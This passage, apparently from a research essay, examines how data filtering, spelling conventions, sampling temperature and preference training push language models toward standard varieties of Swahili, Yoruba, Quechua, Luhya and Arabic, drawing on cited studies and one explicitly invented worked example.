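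For languages with this problem, Penedo and colleagues kept only documents that contained at least one distinctive word or whose web address pointed to the language. They counted a word as distinctive if more than 85% of its occurrences in their reference text were in that language. A variety that shares many words with a larger neighbour will have few distinctive ones. For example, Öktem and colleagues give the same sentence about funerals in coastal and Congo Swahili, and both versions contain *familia inaweza* ("the family can") and *mazishi* ("funeral"). Native speakers checked three languages and found that the filter raised precision from 69% to 95% for Bavarian, but only from 1.75% to 4.14% for Moroccan Arabic. Penedo and colleagues attributed the poor Arabic result to GlotLID's training data.

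#### How much the confidence threshold removes

Penedo and colleagues next set a threshold for how confident the program must be for a page to stay. For each language, they used one standard deviation below the median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. Swahili's scores were so low that its threshold was the minimum, 0.3. To check this choice, they trained a separate small model on the Swahili text left at each of several thresholds and gave all the models the same tests.

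| Minimum score | Pages removed | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 8.8% |
| 0.075 | 5% | 9.7% |
| 0.098 | 10% | 8.7% |
| 0.132 | 20% | 8.8% |
| 0.167 | 30% | 9.2% |
| 0.186 | 50% | 10.9% |
| 0.300 | 64.2% | 10.9% |
| 0.544 | 70% | 11.6% |

The chosen threshold removes almost two-thirds of the pages labelled Swahili, while thresholds of about 0.9 remove only around 5% of Arabic and Russian pages. Much of the discarded "Swahili" is probably not Swahili, because a score below 0.2 means the program had little confidence even in its best guess. But pages in Sheng or Congo Swahili would tend to score low too, and Penedo and colleagues do not break down the discarded pages by content.

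The rising test scores are weaker evidence for the threshold than they look. Scores fluctuate by about a point at the lenient end, so a two-point gain is real but modest. The tests also favour Standard Swahili. Of the seven, KenSwQuAD is based on texts that their collectors describe as Standard Swahili, another uses Wikipedia, and four are translations. A model could lose all its Sheng without scoring lower on any of them.

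#### What the audits found

*Quality at a Glance*, a 2022 audit by Julia Kreutzer and others, found that automatic language labels in many large datasets were wrong. Since then, language identification programs have added many more languages, and developers of collections such as FineWeb2 have begun to set thresholds language by language. Accuracy on ordinary web pages is still poor. Averaged over the languages it covers, GlotLID has an F1 score of 96.5 out of 100 on clean translated sentences, but 68.6 on the web text in CommonLID, which native speakers labelled by hand. F1 combines how many of a language's texts a program finds with how many of its labels are right.

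CommonLID has 4,031 lines under *swa* and 12,383 under *swh*, but none under *swc*, so it cannot show how well any program recognises Congo Swahili. Its builders used existing labelling programs to choose the pages, because a random sample of the web would have contained too little text in most languages. They acknowledge that this method leaves out text the programs fail to recognise. For example, a Sheng page that all of them missed would not have reached a Kenyan annotator.

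### Quality filters and the Wikipedia yardstick

Once a page is labelled Swahili, it must pass a set of quality rules. The FineWeb2 rules require at least 50 words and at least two common words of the language. They also limit repeated text, the number of lines that end without punctuation and the average word length. Penedo and colleagues could not set separate limits for a thousand languages by hand, so for several rules they based each language's limit on measurements of its Wikipedia. For lines without punctuation, for example, they chose a value that would remove the most extreme 10% of that Wikipedia.

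The common-word rule probably does little harm to Swahili's varieties, because a text needs only two common words to pass, and Kenyan and Congolese writers also use *na* ("and") and *ya* ("of"). The rules on length, punctuation and repetition filter by register. A string of comments under a football story is often under 50 words and has few full stops, and a song lyric repeats its chorus. A Zanzibari's comments would fail these rules just as a Nairobian's would, but the rules affect colloquial Kenyan Swahili more because so much of it appears in comments and lyrics, whereas standard Swahili also appears in news reports and encyclopedia articles.

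Wikipedia is a less reliable reference for some languages than for others. Penedo and colleagues found two terabytes of pages labeled as Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers, but most were in English or German. The list of common Dagbani words was full of English because it came from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had pasted in English articles to translate later. Filtering with a cleaned list removed more than 99% of the pages. Swahili has a larger Wikipedia and a better list, but its filtering limits are still based on the assumption that good Swahili text looks like an encyclopedia.

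Newer collections replace some of these rules with statistical methods. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) uses trained models to filter FineWeb2 again for 20 languages. How such a model rates a page's quality depends on the examples its developers give it. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which covers 2,282 languages, removes anomalous documents, meaning those that differ from the rest. In a collection of mostly news and Wikipedia, a page of Sheng could count as an anomaly, depending on which features the software compares.

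Filtering also misses a lot of bad text. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) examined the Somali part of HPLT v2, another large web collection, after its builders had cleaned it. Exact duplicates made up 17.3% of the documents, and 56.1% contained garbled characters. These figures may not hold for Swahili, but they are evidence against assuming that the text a filter removes is always worse than the text it keeps.

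### Copies, translations and machine-made text

Removing duplicates is the only stage that works against Standard Swahili. A wire story may appear on fifty news sites and a Bible passage on as many religious ones, and FineWeb2 keeps a single copy of each. It uses MinHash, which estimates how many five-word sequences two documents have in common. If they share a fraction *s* of their sequences, the chance that the program treats them as copies is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 92% when *s* is 0.8 and about 5% when *s* is 0.5. FineWeb2 would keep both a standard text and its Sheng version, because changing one word in ten at random lowers *s* to about 0.42 and the chance to about 1%.

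Standard Swahili then regains some of the weight it lost in deduplication. Penedo and colleagues found that documents with a moderate number of copies passed the quality filters more often than documents that appeared once or a great many times. This held in most of the languages they checked, though the pattern varied with the size of the collection. For training, they therefore repeat documents from the groups that passed most often, up to ten times. A news report that several sites copied may reach the model ten times, while a forum post that nobody copied reaches it once.

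Machine translation adds text in standard Swahili. Google and Microsoft both offer Swahili translation, and a website that uses either service will publish Swahili in whatever variety the service produces. None of the FineWeb2 filters checks for machine translation, and a fluent translated page, with full sentences and proper punctuation, should pass them easily. As more sites do this, a larger share of the Swahili on the web will come from earlier models rather than people.

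### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to show the combined effect of these stages, because nobody has measured the real ones. It starts with 100 documents, of which 70 are in Standard Swahili, 20 in colloquial Kenyan Swahili and 10 in Congo Swahili. Language identification keeps 95% of the standard documents, 50% of the Kenyan and 30% of the Congolese. The quality filter then keeps 80%, 40% and 40% of the remaining documents, respectively.

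| Stage | Standard | Colloquial Kenyan | Congolese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| After language identification | 66.5 | 10 | 3 | 79.5 |
| After quality filter | 53.2 | 4 | 1.2 | 58.4 |
| Final share | 91% | 7% | 2% | 100% |

The two stages raised Standard Swahili's share of the documents from 70% to 91%, even though they removed almost a quarter of the standard documents. A standard document had a 76% chance of surviving both stages, about six times the 12% chance of a Congolese one. Neither stage looks drastic alone, but the survival rates multiply, and a third stage with the same bias would widen the gap again.

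### Instructions to writers and annotators

The instructions given to annotators also shape a dataset. CommonLID asked its annotators to label a line that mixes languages with the one they considered "dominant". Its builders later removed lines that a program classified as English, with exceptions for five languages that the program often mistook for English. Swahili was not one of them. A line of Sheng would therefore have been labelled Swahili, labelled English or removed, depending on its mix of languages.

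Kencorpus, Common Voice and the Congo Swahili translation project all collected Swahili on purpose, and they handled its varieties in different ways.

#### Kencorpus

To build *Kencorpus*, a collection of Kenyan text and speech, Wanjawa, Wanzare and colleagues (2022) sent researchers to communities, schools, media houses and publishers. *State of NLP in Kenya*, a survey of the country's language technology by Amol, Chimoto and colleagues (2024), reports that the Swahili part has 2,585 texts with about 1.8 million words, plus 19 hours of speech. Wanjawa and colleagues acknowledge that Swahili has many dialects and that their texts may differ slightly by region, but they treat all the material as Standard Swahili because most of it is the Swahili used in offices and classrooms.

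That is a fair description of most of the texts, and it saved a small project a lot of labelling, but later users cannot pick out whatever Kenyan usage the texts contain. The decision also had effects beyond Kencorpus, because its team wrote 7,537 questions and answers about 1,445 of the Swahili texts to make KenSwQuAD, one of the seven tests that Penedo and colleagues used when they set their Swahili filters.

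The Swahili texts of Kencorpus contain about 0.3% as many words as the Swahili in FineWeb2. *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) reports that African projects typically produce tens of thousands of words or hundreds of hours of speech, while Meta trained its Llama 2 model on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A careful collection of Sheng on the scale of Kencorpus would barely change a model's pretraining unless developers gave it extra weight.

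#### Common Voice

For Common Voice, Mozilla's speech collection, volunteers read sentences aloud and other volunteers check the recordings. Amol and colleagues count 973 hours of Swahili speech and 101,669 sentences, which is more than half a minute of speech per sentence, so several people must have read each one.

Recording people reading sentences aloud is a good way to collect accents, since a reader from Mombasa and one from Kisumu will pronounce the same sentence differently. It is much worse for collecting differences in grammar, because a reader from upcountry Kenya who is given *nilikuwa dukani* ("I was at the shop") will read it as written, even if they would phrase it differently at home.

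Mozilla consulted linguists, and Mozilla Foundation's *Corpus Development of Kiswahili Speech Recognition Test and Evaluation sets* (2022) also describes a separate test set for checking how well speech recognition works for groups that the main data is likely to under-represent. Researchers already knew that such systems tend to be less accurate for women and for people over 30, and the foundation adds accents, dialects and language variants as possible sources of bias. Such a test set can show that a system fails speakers from a particular place, but correcting the failure would take more training data from those speakers.

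#### Congo Swahili for aid workers

Translators without Borders began working in eastern DR Congo in 2019, during an Ebola outbreak, and later ran a chatbot there that answered questions about COVID-19. Öktem and colleagues wanted a translation system for this work and argued that one trained only on coastal Swahili could garble sensitive messages. Their example is "Once the test is negative, the family can take care of the funeral themselves". The coastal version uses *hasi* for "negative", but Congo Swahili has no common word for this, so its version says, in effect, "if the test shows that someone is not sick".

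They commissioned Congo Swahili translations of 25,302 everyday French sentences and added about 7,300 from medical and humanitarian texts. That was too little to train a translation system, so they first trained on a mixture of about 1.84 million sentences, about 70% of them in coastal Swahili. In part of this mixture, the Swahili came from Wikipedia and news sites and had been machine-translated into French. They then trained further on Congo Swahili, most of it from JW300, and finally only on their own translations.

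Pretraining with coastal Swahili improved translation as measured by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. On everyday sentences, it raised the score by 1.5 points for translation into French and 1.8 points for translation into Congo Swahili. On medical sentences, the full method raised the score by 2.4 and 3.5 points, respectively. A large supply of text in the standard variety can therefore help translation for a smaller variety, provided that developers then train the model on the smaller variety.

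The last stage of training, on the project's own translations, raised scores on everyday sentences but lowered them on Jehovah's Witness texts. Both were in Congo Swahili, so the system was adapting to register within one dialect. A human evaluator judged that 75% of the translations into French conveyed the main message. That makes the system useful for sorting incoming questions, but a 25% failure rate is too high for unchecked health advice.

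### Do the filters only record what people write?

One could object that nothing in this process is biased. People speak many kinds of Swahili but write mostly one, and a web corpus contains what people wrote. If 97% of Swahili pages are in the standard dialect to begin with, a dataset with the same share represents them accurately.

Even people who write in another variety move towards the standard, without a filter changing their text. The Kivu farmers' document in Bose's study uses *vikundi* instead of *bikundi*. Similarly, the Congolese example that Öktem and colleagues print has Congolese vocabulary, but its word for "tests" is *vipimo*, with the coastal prefix *vi-*.

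Filters can have little effect on the standard's share when the record is already lopsided. If the 100 documents in the worked example were 97 standard, 2 Kenyan and 1 Congolese, with the same survival rates, the standard's share would rise only from 97% to 99.3%. But four in five Kenyan documents would still disappear, which matters to anyone who wants a model that can write colloquial Kenyan Swahili on request. A model can learn a rare variety from a small share of a large corpus if that share contains enough text. So even if the objection is right about why the standard comes first, the filters may still be responsible for how much a model learns of other varieties.

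Deciding between these possibilities requires measuring each variety's share of the pages before any filtering and the proportion of its pages kept at each stage. Penedo and colleagues have already released a version of FineWeb2 from before the quality filters, and the file listing of Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* includes a folder of removed documents for at least one language. Speakers from Tanzania, Kenya and the Congo could label a mixed sample of kept and removed Swahili pages without knowing which were which. They could use the classification in *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025), which built a test set that includes Sheng, dialect forms and mixing with English.

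The pages that language identification rejected are harder to study, because the pre-filter release already excludes them. Researchers would have to go back to Common Crawl and choose pages by source, such as Kenyan discussion forums or Congolese radio sites, so that no labelling program affected the sample. They would also need to compare Sheng and Standard Swahili chats of the same length. If both survive equally often, the filters are selecting by register, and a developer could correct that by relaxing the rules on length and punctuation. If the Sheng chats survive less often, the labelling program needs Sheng examples.

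A simple random sample would contain too few pages in the rarer varieties, so the researchers would have to seek those out. With 200 pages of each variety, an estimated survival rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish rates like the 76% and 20% in the worked example.

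## Languages with rival standards or none

Swahili had an official standard decades before anyone built a dataset of it. Most Yoruba speakers accept a single written standard, though it differs from much regional speech. Quechua writers disagree about spelling, and the Luhya of western Kenya have never agreed on a standard. Dataset makers face a different decision in each case, and they sometimes make it without noticing.

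### Yoruba: one accepted standard

About 47 million people speak Yoruba, most of them in south-western Nigeria. Linguists count between twelve and twenty-six dialects. The standard grew out of the speech of Oyo and has no serious rival in print. A developer who collects published Yoruba therefore adopts this standard as the model's norm without having to choose.

A model learns the standard as people write it, which differs slightly from the standard in grammar books. Yoruba spelling uses accents for tone and dots under some letters, but news sites, including the BBC's, often leave them out. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) gives the example of *èdè* ("language") and *edé* ("crayfish"), which both become *ede*. A model trained on such pages would learn standard words and grammar with non-standard spelling.

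In *Voices Unheard*, Ahia, Aremu and colleagues (2024) measured how well systems built on Standard Yoruba handle other dialects. They collected 1,506 sentences of Standard Yoruba and paid native speakers to translate each one into the Ife, Ijebu and Ilaje dialects. The resulting dataset is called YORÙLECT. The word for "they", for instance, is *awọn* in Standard Yoruba and Ijebu, *ighọn* in Ife and *àghan* in Ilaje.

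Existing systems first translated 502 test sentences from each variety into English. The table gives their BLEU scores (higher is better). The sentences mean the same thing in every row, so differences between rows come from the variety, not from harder material.

| Variety | Google Translate | NLLB, Meta's open model | NLLB after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.5 | 16.5 | still below Google |
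| Ijebu | 18.2 | 7.3 | 22.0 |
| Ife | 17.2 | 7.5 | 23.0 |
| Ilaje | 12.7 | 5.8 | 18.6 |

Google Translate's score fell by more than half on nonstandard Yoruba. These results date from June 2024 and newer systems have probably improved on them, but the size of the gap shows that a good model of the standard may do little for speakers of other dialects. The gap was smaller in speech recognition, but the best system, Meta's MMS, was of little use even to speakers of the standard. It got 72.5% of words wrong in Standard Yoruba and about 84% to 85% in Ife and Ilaje.

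The last column shows the effect of training NLLB on about 800 sentences per variety, which a few translators could produce in two months. This training was enough for NLLB to beat Google on all three regional dialects. Native speakers also preferred NLLB's translations for Ife and Ijebu. For Ilaje they gave Google slightly higher marks, 2.73 out of 5 against 2.63 for conveying the meaning, so the gain there may lie mostly in matching the style of the reference translations.

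Understanding a dialect is easier for a model than writing it. Ahia and colleagues didn't test systems without extra training on translation into Ife or Ilaje, since their original training wouldn't have taught them to write either dialect. Even after the extra training, the systems translated less well from English into the dialects than from the dialects into English. A model like this can partly understand an Ilaje speaker but will answer in Standard Yoruba.

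YORÙLECT also starts from the standard, since its sentences were written in Standard Yoruba, for Bible study manuals, news articles and TED talks, and then translated into dialects such as Ife and Ilaje. The researchers acknowledge that the translations may carry traces of the source text. The sentences are also fairly formal, so the dataset covers three regional dialects but contains hardly any of the casual speech in which people mostly use them.

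The translators also had to decide how to spell these dialects. Standard Yoruba writes the sound *kp* as *p*, as in *pè* ("call") and *pé* ("that"). In the sample sentences that Ahia and colleagues print, the Ilaje version of a religious sentence has *kpè*, but the Ilaje version of a news sentence has *pé*. Two people worked on each dialect and took different kinds of text, so the inconsistency probably reflects their different spelling habits. It is small, but a model trained on the sentences would learn it as a feature of Ilaje. It also makes one of the paper's analyses harder to interpret. The researchers counted how many letters they would have to change to turn each dialect's sentences into Standard Yoruba, a measure that treats a translator's spelling habits as differences between dialects. They found that this count predicted translation quality poorly. Ijebu was further from the standard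 than Ilaje but scored higher.

Arabic is a more extreme version of the same situation. Schools, newspapers and governments from Morocco to Iraq write Modern Standard Arabic, and nearly everyone accepts it as the correct written form, but nobody grows up speaking it. People speak Egyptian, Moroccan or another regional Arabic at home and often type it in private messages. Linguists call this arrangement *diglossia*, a term Charles Ferguson made standard in 1959. Dialect and register are separate in principle, but they nearly coincide in Arabic because moving to a formal situation means moving to a different variety. A dataset of Arabic news follows a standard that its readers accept for news. A chatbot that learns its Arabic from the same dataset will also use that standard in friendly conversation, where no Arabic speaker would. An Arabic model therefore needs two norms and has to use each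 in the situations where it applies.

### Quechua: two ways to spell the same word

Quechua is a family of languages in the Andes. Its largest branch, Southern Quechua, has around five million speakers, mainly in Peru and Bolivia. In Peru it includes Chanca, spoken around Ayacucho, and Collao, spoken around Cusco and Puno. Southern Quechua has official spelling rules, but some people reject them.

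The main dispute over Quechua spelling is about vowels. Quechua distinguishes three, *a*, *i* and *u*, but next to certain consonants, chiefly *q*, speakers pronounce *i* and *u* more like *e* and *o*. Cusco can therefore be written *Qusqu* or *Qosqo*, and a Quechua speaker pronounces both the same way. According to the linguist Adelaar, one practice uses *e* and *o* only in words borrowed from Spanish, and the other uses them in native words as well. Social pressure adds to the dispute, because Quechua speakers are often unsure which vowel to use in Spanish and other people look down on them for it.

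Quechua can be written with three vowel letters or five. Supporters of three argue that the lowered vowels never change a word's meaning, so speakers supply them automatically. Five letters suit people who learned to read in Spanish, because the spelling then matches what they hear. Peru's education ministry chose five vowels in 1975 and changed to three in 1985. *Disputed Issues in Quechua*, which favours three, describes the supporters of five as mostly middle-aged and older people who learned to write in Spanish and are not linguists. That may be true, but it also says that they publish a considerable amount in Quechua, so anyone collecting Quechua text will collect their work.

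A congress in Cusco in February 1987 failed to settle the matter. The secretary of its alphabet commission reported a tied vote, but *First Congress of the Quechua language and Aymara language* (1987) records that others questioned that result. According to Cusco's Quechua academy, which favours five vowels, most delegations disagreed with the commission's leaders, who then walked out (Villasante Ortiz, *El alfabeto quechua y el primer congreso de academias*).

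Anyone who builds a Quechua dataset faces this dispute. If the spellings are left mixed, a model has to learn that *Qusqu* and *Qosqo* are the same word. A word with three vowels that can each be spelled two ways could appear in as many as eight spellings. Quechua also builds long words by adding suffixes, so most individual word forms are already rare. In a dataset with a few dozen hours of speech, splitting a rare word among eight spellings may leave the model with too few examples of any of them.

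Most builders therefore convert everything to one spelling. *Huqariq* (2022), a project that recorded volunteers speaking Peru's indigenous languages, used software to apply the education and culture ministries' spelling rules to its Southern Quechua sentences. *Giving Voice to the Constitution* (2026), which trained a system to read Peru's constitution aloud, converted all its Quechua transcripts to a standardised Southern Quechua. Its Spanish recordings came from speakers in Spain, Argentina, Chile, Puerto Rico and elsewhere, but their transcripts needed no conversion because Spanish-speaking countries have long agreed on spelling.

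The builders preferred the ministries' spelling because software for it already existed. Their engineering decisions were sensible, and as a result every model trained on the data learns that spelling. An academy member in Cusco who says *Qosqo* to a speech recogniser trained on such transcripts will see *Qusqu*.

Converting the vowels loses little, since the surrounding consonants mostly determine whether a vowel sounds like *i* or *e*, and a program could restore the five-vowel spelling. Converting the consonants can lose information permanently. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Indigenous American Languages* (2023) describes Siminchik, 97 hours of radio speech in both Chanca and Collao, whose builders converted the transcripts with a tool that follows Chanca spelling. "To work" is *llamkay* in Ayacucho and *llank'ay* in Cusco, where the apostrophe marks a popping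 *k* that Chanca doesn't have. If the tool writes *llamkay* for both, no rule can recover which one the speaker said. The vowel dispute has had far more attention, but losing the consonants may matter more for a speaker from Cusco.

Dataset builders can avoid choosing one standard only if they record which one each text follows. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) presents a translation dataset for Nheengatu, an Amazonian language with several competing spelling norms. It labels every sentence with the tradition it was written in, and argues that any later decision to unify the spelling must be reversible. The labels let a developer train on all the data and then ask the model for one tradition at a time. Without them, the model will tend towards whichever spelling is more common. Some datasets don't even identify the language variety. *Killkan* (2024), a speech dataset for the Quechua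 of Ecuador, points out that an earlier set of translations from Peru and Bolivia does not specify which variety of Quechua it contains.

Institutions defend several written forms of Quechua, and whoever prepares a model's data has usually chosen one as the norm before training starts.

### Luhya: no standard to copy

Luhya is the name of both a people and a group of related Bantu languages in western Kenya and eastern Uganda. *Phoneme Recognition through Fine Tuning of Phonetic Representations* (Siminyu, Li and colleagues, 2021) puts the Kenyan Luhya at 6.8 million, the country's second-largest ethnic group, and describes them as about nineteen communities that united politically in the first half of the twentieth century. Other sources count seventeen dialects. Linguists still debate whether these are dialects or separate languages. Early missionaries introduced competing spelling systems,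 and no system has been generally accepted since.

*The Making and Unmaking of African Languages* (MacArthur, 2012) follows the Luyia Language Committee, which set out in the 1940s to create one written language from the varieties of western Kenya. It worked at about the same time as the Swahili committee and also had missionary support. The effort encouraged communities to compete over the varieties and did not merge them. In 1942 a local council voted to spell the group's name "Luyia", but "Luhya" remains common.

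Kioko, Mbori and colleagues (2012) made a newer attempt in *A Unified Orthography for Bantu Languages of Kenya*, with shared spelling rules for eleven languages drawn up at a meeting in Nairobi. They call Luhya a "group of languages" but give it only one column in their tables of sounds and one sample text. A Luhya speaker can't tell from the rules which variety's words to write.

Kencorpus, the Kenyan collection whose makers treated its Swahili as Standard Swahili, also has a Luhya part. Wanjawa and colleagues say they had the resources for only three of Luhya's seventeen dialects. They chose Lubukusu and Lulogooli because these have the most speakers, and Lumarachi because its speakers live next to speakers of Dholuo, an unrelated language, and might show its influence. They also had easy access to the area and people to work with there. These are reasonable grounds for a short project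 during a pandemic, but none of them concerns which Luhya dialect a future model should use.

| Dialect | Texts | Words | Share of words | Hours of speech | Share of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lulogooli | 369 | 1,328,888 | 58% | 12.4 | 21% |
| Lubukusu | 135 | 876,257 | 39% | 30.2 | 52% |
| Lumarachi | 483 | 67,812 | 3% | 15.6 | 27% |

Lumarachi has the most texts but by far the fewest words, because its texts average 140 words each and the Lubukusu ones about 6,500. The balance of words between dialects therefore depends on the length of the documents that happened to be available. A language model built from all the text under the label "Luhya" would be trained mostly on Lulogooli, while a speech recogniser built from all the recordings would be trained mostly on Lubukusu. The same dataset could give "Luhya" two different norms, depending on the product. Wanjawa and colleagues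 labelled each item with its dialect, so a careful developer can avoid this, though the files are easy to merge.

The project's cleaners also had to decide what counted as correct when they fixed spelling, grammar and sentence structure in the handwritten school compositions, which make up about 12% of the words in Kencorpus. They left texts from publishers and the media unchanged. They could check Swahili spelling against a dictionary that schools recognise, but Luhya has no agreed spelling, so they had to rely on their own judgement or the habits of whichever books they knew.

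Other datasets add other dialects, for equally local reasons. Everlyn Chimoto and Bruce Bassett's *Very Low Resource Sentence Alignment* (2022) matches English sentences with "Luhya" ones written in Lumarama, a dialect with about 43,000 speakers, well under 1% of the Kenyan Luhya. Chimoto and Bassett used it because a Bible translation existed. Siminyu and colleagues worked on Lusaamia because recordings of the New Testament were available online, and on Lubukusu because one of the researchers was compiling a dictionary of it. The Universities' Mission likewise studied the Swahili of Zanzibar because the mission had moved there.

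Siminyu and colleagues avoided the spelling problem by training their system to write the sounds it heard in a phonetic alphabet, which is the same for every language. After training on 100 recorded sentences of Lusaamia, the share of sounds it got wrong fell from 37.4% to 15.5%. For Lubukusu, where each recording held a single word, 100 recordings lowered it only from 52.5% to 41.2%, though the full set of several thousand brought it down to 5.2%. Adding a variety can therefore need little recorded data, at least for recognising sounds. But people don't ordinarily write in phonetic symbols, so a product that shows Luhya text to its users still has to choose a spelling.

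A dataset like this could make Lulogooli the first written standard for Luhya without anyone deciding that it should. A company that wants to offer Luhya might train a model on the largest collection it can find. The model would write mostly Lulogooli, with the spellings of Kencorpus's publishers, and the company would call the result Luhya. People who had never seen their language in an app would copy the model's spellings, and other developers would use it to generate training text because it was the only one available.

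There are good reasons to doubt that it would go this far. The committee of the 1940s had missionary support, and a grammar came out in 1947, but Luhya speakers still did not adopt a common language. A chatbot has less authority than a school. Many Luhya can also switch to Swahili or English when a "Luhya" app sounds foreign to them, and a Bukusu user may well do so. But the model will keep producing the same variety in every reply, whether or not anyone has accepted it. The evidence supports only the early steps: the datasets exist, convenience shaped their mix of dialects, and at least one is called "Luhya" but contains a single small dialect.

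### Copying, taking sides and creating

A dataset *copies* a standard when one codified variety already exists, most people who write the language try to write in it, and the builders collect what those people wrote. Filters and other choices by the builders can still change how much of the other varieties survives, but the same variety would dominate without them.

The builders of a dataset *take sides* when a language has at least two written norms in use, each with defenders, and they convert the text to one norm or collect only from sources that use it. This is true whether they act out of conviction or their software converts the text automatically. They avoid taking sides if they keep each text in its original form and label its norm, so that later users can choose.

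A dataset *creates* a norm only if the variety has no agreed written form, so that the builders have to choose words and spellings themselves, and other people then treat those choices as the reference. Until others do, the dataset is only a sample with some arbitrary spellings. Labels help less here than they do with Quechua, because a developer can use a label to identify Lulogooli but not to learn how to spell it.

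These descriptions apply to a variety within a dataset, so one dataset can fit several of them. YORÙLECT copies a norm for Standard Yoruba, but it could create one for Ilaje if developers adopt it widely. Swahili data also differ by variety. A web collection copies Standard Swahili, while the Jehovah's Witness translators behind most Congo Swahili data had to decide many questions of wording and spelling without an official Congolese standard. Whoever builds the first large collection of Sheng will have to make similar decisions, starting with whose Sheng to collect.

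## Why the commonest variety becomes the model's default

If 91% of the Swahili in a model's corpus is in the standard variety, as in the invented filtering example, a model that copied the corpus exactly would use another variety in about one reply out of eleven. In practice, a model tends to use the majority variety almost all the time, for two reasons. The software that picks the model's words favours the most likely ones, and the people who rate its answers may favour the standard too.

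### From 91% to nearly all

A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the software around it picks one. Picking in proportion to these probabilities would produce too many odd words, so developers usually make the likely pieces more likely by setting a number called the temperature, *T*, below 1. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As *T* approaches 0, the software picks the most likely piece almost every time.

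Rescaling does not affect the ratio between two options, so the odds between them follow a simple rule:

odds after = (odds before)^(1/*T*)

If a reply has a 91% chance of being in Standard Swahili and a 9% chance of being in another variety, the odds are 10.1 to 1 in favor of Standard Swahili. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises those odds to about 27 to 1 and reduces the other variety's share from 9% to 3.5%.

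Preference judgements can have the same effect. Developers often train a second model to score answers as raters would, then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. In the usual mathematical treatment, this multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score and β limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. If the standard version of an answer scores one unit higher and β is 1, its odds grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. The other variety's share then falls to 3.5% before any sampling effect. A one-unit gap means that raters pick the standard version 73% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal, which is not an extreme preference.

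| Temperature | Other variety's share, raters neutral | Other variety's share, raters prefer the standard by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 3.5% |
| 0.7 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Always the likeliest | 0% | 0% |

Rarer varieties lose a larger fraction of their share. The 9% in the filtering example was 7% colloquial Kenyan Swahili and 2% Congo Swahili. If the software chooses among all three varieties at *T* = 0.7, the Kenyan share falls to 2.5% and the Congolese share to 0.4%.

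### When the prompt is in Sheng

This arithmetic leaves out the prompt, which matters more than any factor it includes. A model's probabilities depend on the text so far, including any Sheng the user has written. Suppose people in the corpus who commented in Sheng usually got answers in Sheng, so that a Sheng prompt multiplies the odds of a Sheng reply over a standard one by fifty. If the whole 9% is Sheng, the odds change from 10.1 to 1 against a Sheng reply to 4.9 to 1 in favour, a share of 83%. Sampling at *T* = 0.7 then raises that share to 91%, because a temperature below 1 favours whichever variety is already more likely.

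Raters who prefer the standard can undo this. One unit of preference would cut the 83% to 65%, and 1.6 units would make the two varieties equally likely. With any stronger preference, software that always picks the most likely option would answer every Sheng prompt in Standard Swahili. Whether a real model replies in Sheng therefore depends on how strongly it learned to match the user and how strongly post-training pushed it toward Standard Swahili.

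A model generates text one piece at a time, rather than choosing a variety once for the whole reply, as the example also assumes. Each piece becomes context for the next, so a reply that opens in Sheng is likely to continue in Sheng. The standard has its advantage at the opening, because a chatbot's reply resembles encyclopedia entries and advice pages more than comment threads, and those pages contain less Sheng. The probability that a reply starts in Sheng may therefore be well below Sheng's share of the corpus.

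### Understanding, writing and choosing

Understanding a variety, writing it and using it unprompted are separate abilities. A Nairobi student may follow Congo Swahili on the radio without being able to speak it, and may speak fluent Sheng but answer a teacher in Standard Swahili. Similarly, a chatbot that replies to Sheng in Standard Swahili may understand Sheng but be unable to write it, or may be able to write it but default to the standard. The first problem needs more data, while the second may need only an instruction.

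The clearest evidence comes from Arabic. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim et al., 2024) tested nine models on the dialects of eight countries. Its prompts were instructions written in each dialect that contained everyday phrases, tweets, song lyrics or encyclopedia sentences. Software scored each reply by multiplying the probability that it was in dialect at all by the probability that the dialect was the right country's. Almost all scores were below 0.5, and in the hardest dialects no model scored above 0.2. Most of the failed replies were in Modern Standard Arabic rather than a neighbouring dialect.

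The models understood dialect better than they wrote it. They translated dialect into English better than English into dialect, although these scores are not strictly comparable because dialect spelling varies and the scoring method counts matching words. Ratings by two Egyptians and a Syrian support the finding. The raters found the post-trained models fluent and mostly able to do what the user asked, but poor at keeping to the dialect. More dialectal replies were no less fluent.

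The models' rankings also support treating the abilities as separate. Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, was among the best at replying in the user's own dialect, but it failed completely when asked in English to reply in a named dialect. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the only model to score above 0.13 on those English requests, and it did so for only half of the dialects, but it was one of the weaker models at matching the dialect a user wrote in. One of the researchers needed fourteen turns to get ChatGPT to use Egyptian Arabic.

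Robinson and colleagues suspected that post-training was partly responsible, since the examples developers use for it are mostly in the standard variety. Cohere's Command-R+ did keep to the dialect better before post-training, partly because that version tended to repeat the prompt. But Llama 3.1 did about as well after post-training as before, so post-training doesn't always push a model towards the standard. Giving Command-R+ five example exchanges in dialect raised its scores in every case they tried.

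In a newer study, *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) come close to isolating choice. They gave dialect prompts to two models built for Arabic, ALLaM and Fanar, and always took the most likely next piece of text, as in the last row of the table above. They used the same scoring method, first with no instruction about dialect and then with an explicit request for dialect.

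| Dialect of the prompt | ALLaM, no instruction | ALLaM, asked for dialect | Fanar, no instruction | Fanar, asked for dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.306 | 0.631 | 0.018 | 0.383 |
| Moroccan | 0.168 | 0.518 | 0.025 | 0.345 |
| Syrian | 0.094 | 0.260 | 0.006 | 0.158 |
| Saudi | 0.036 | 0.194 | 0.004 | 0.028 |

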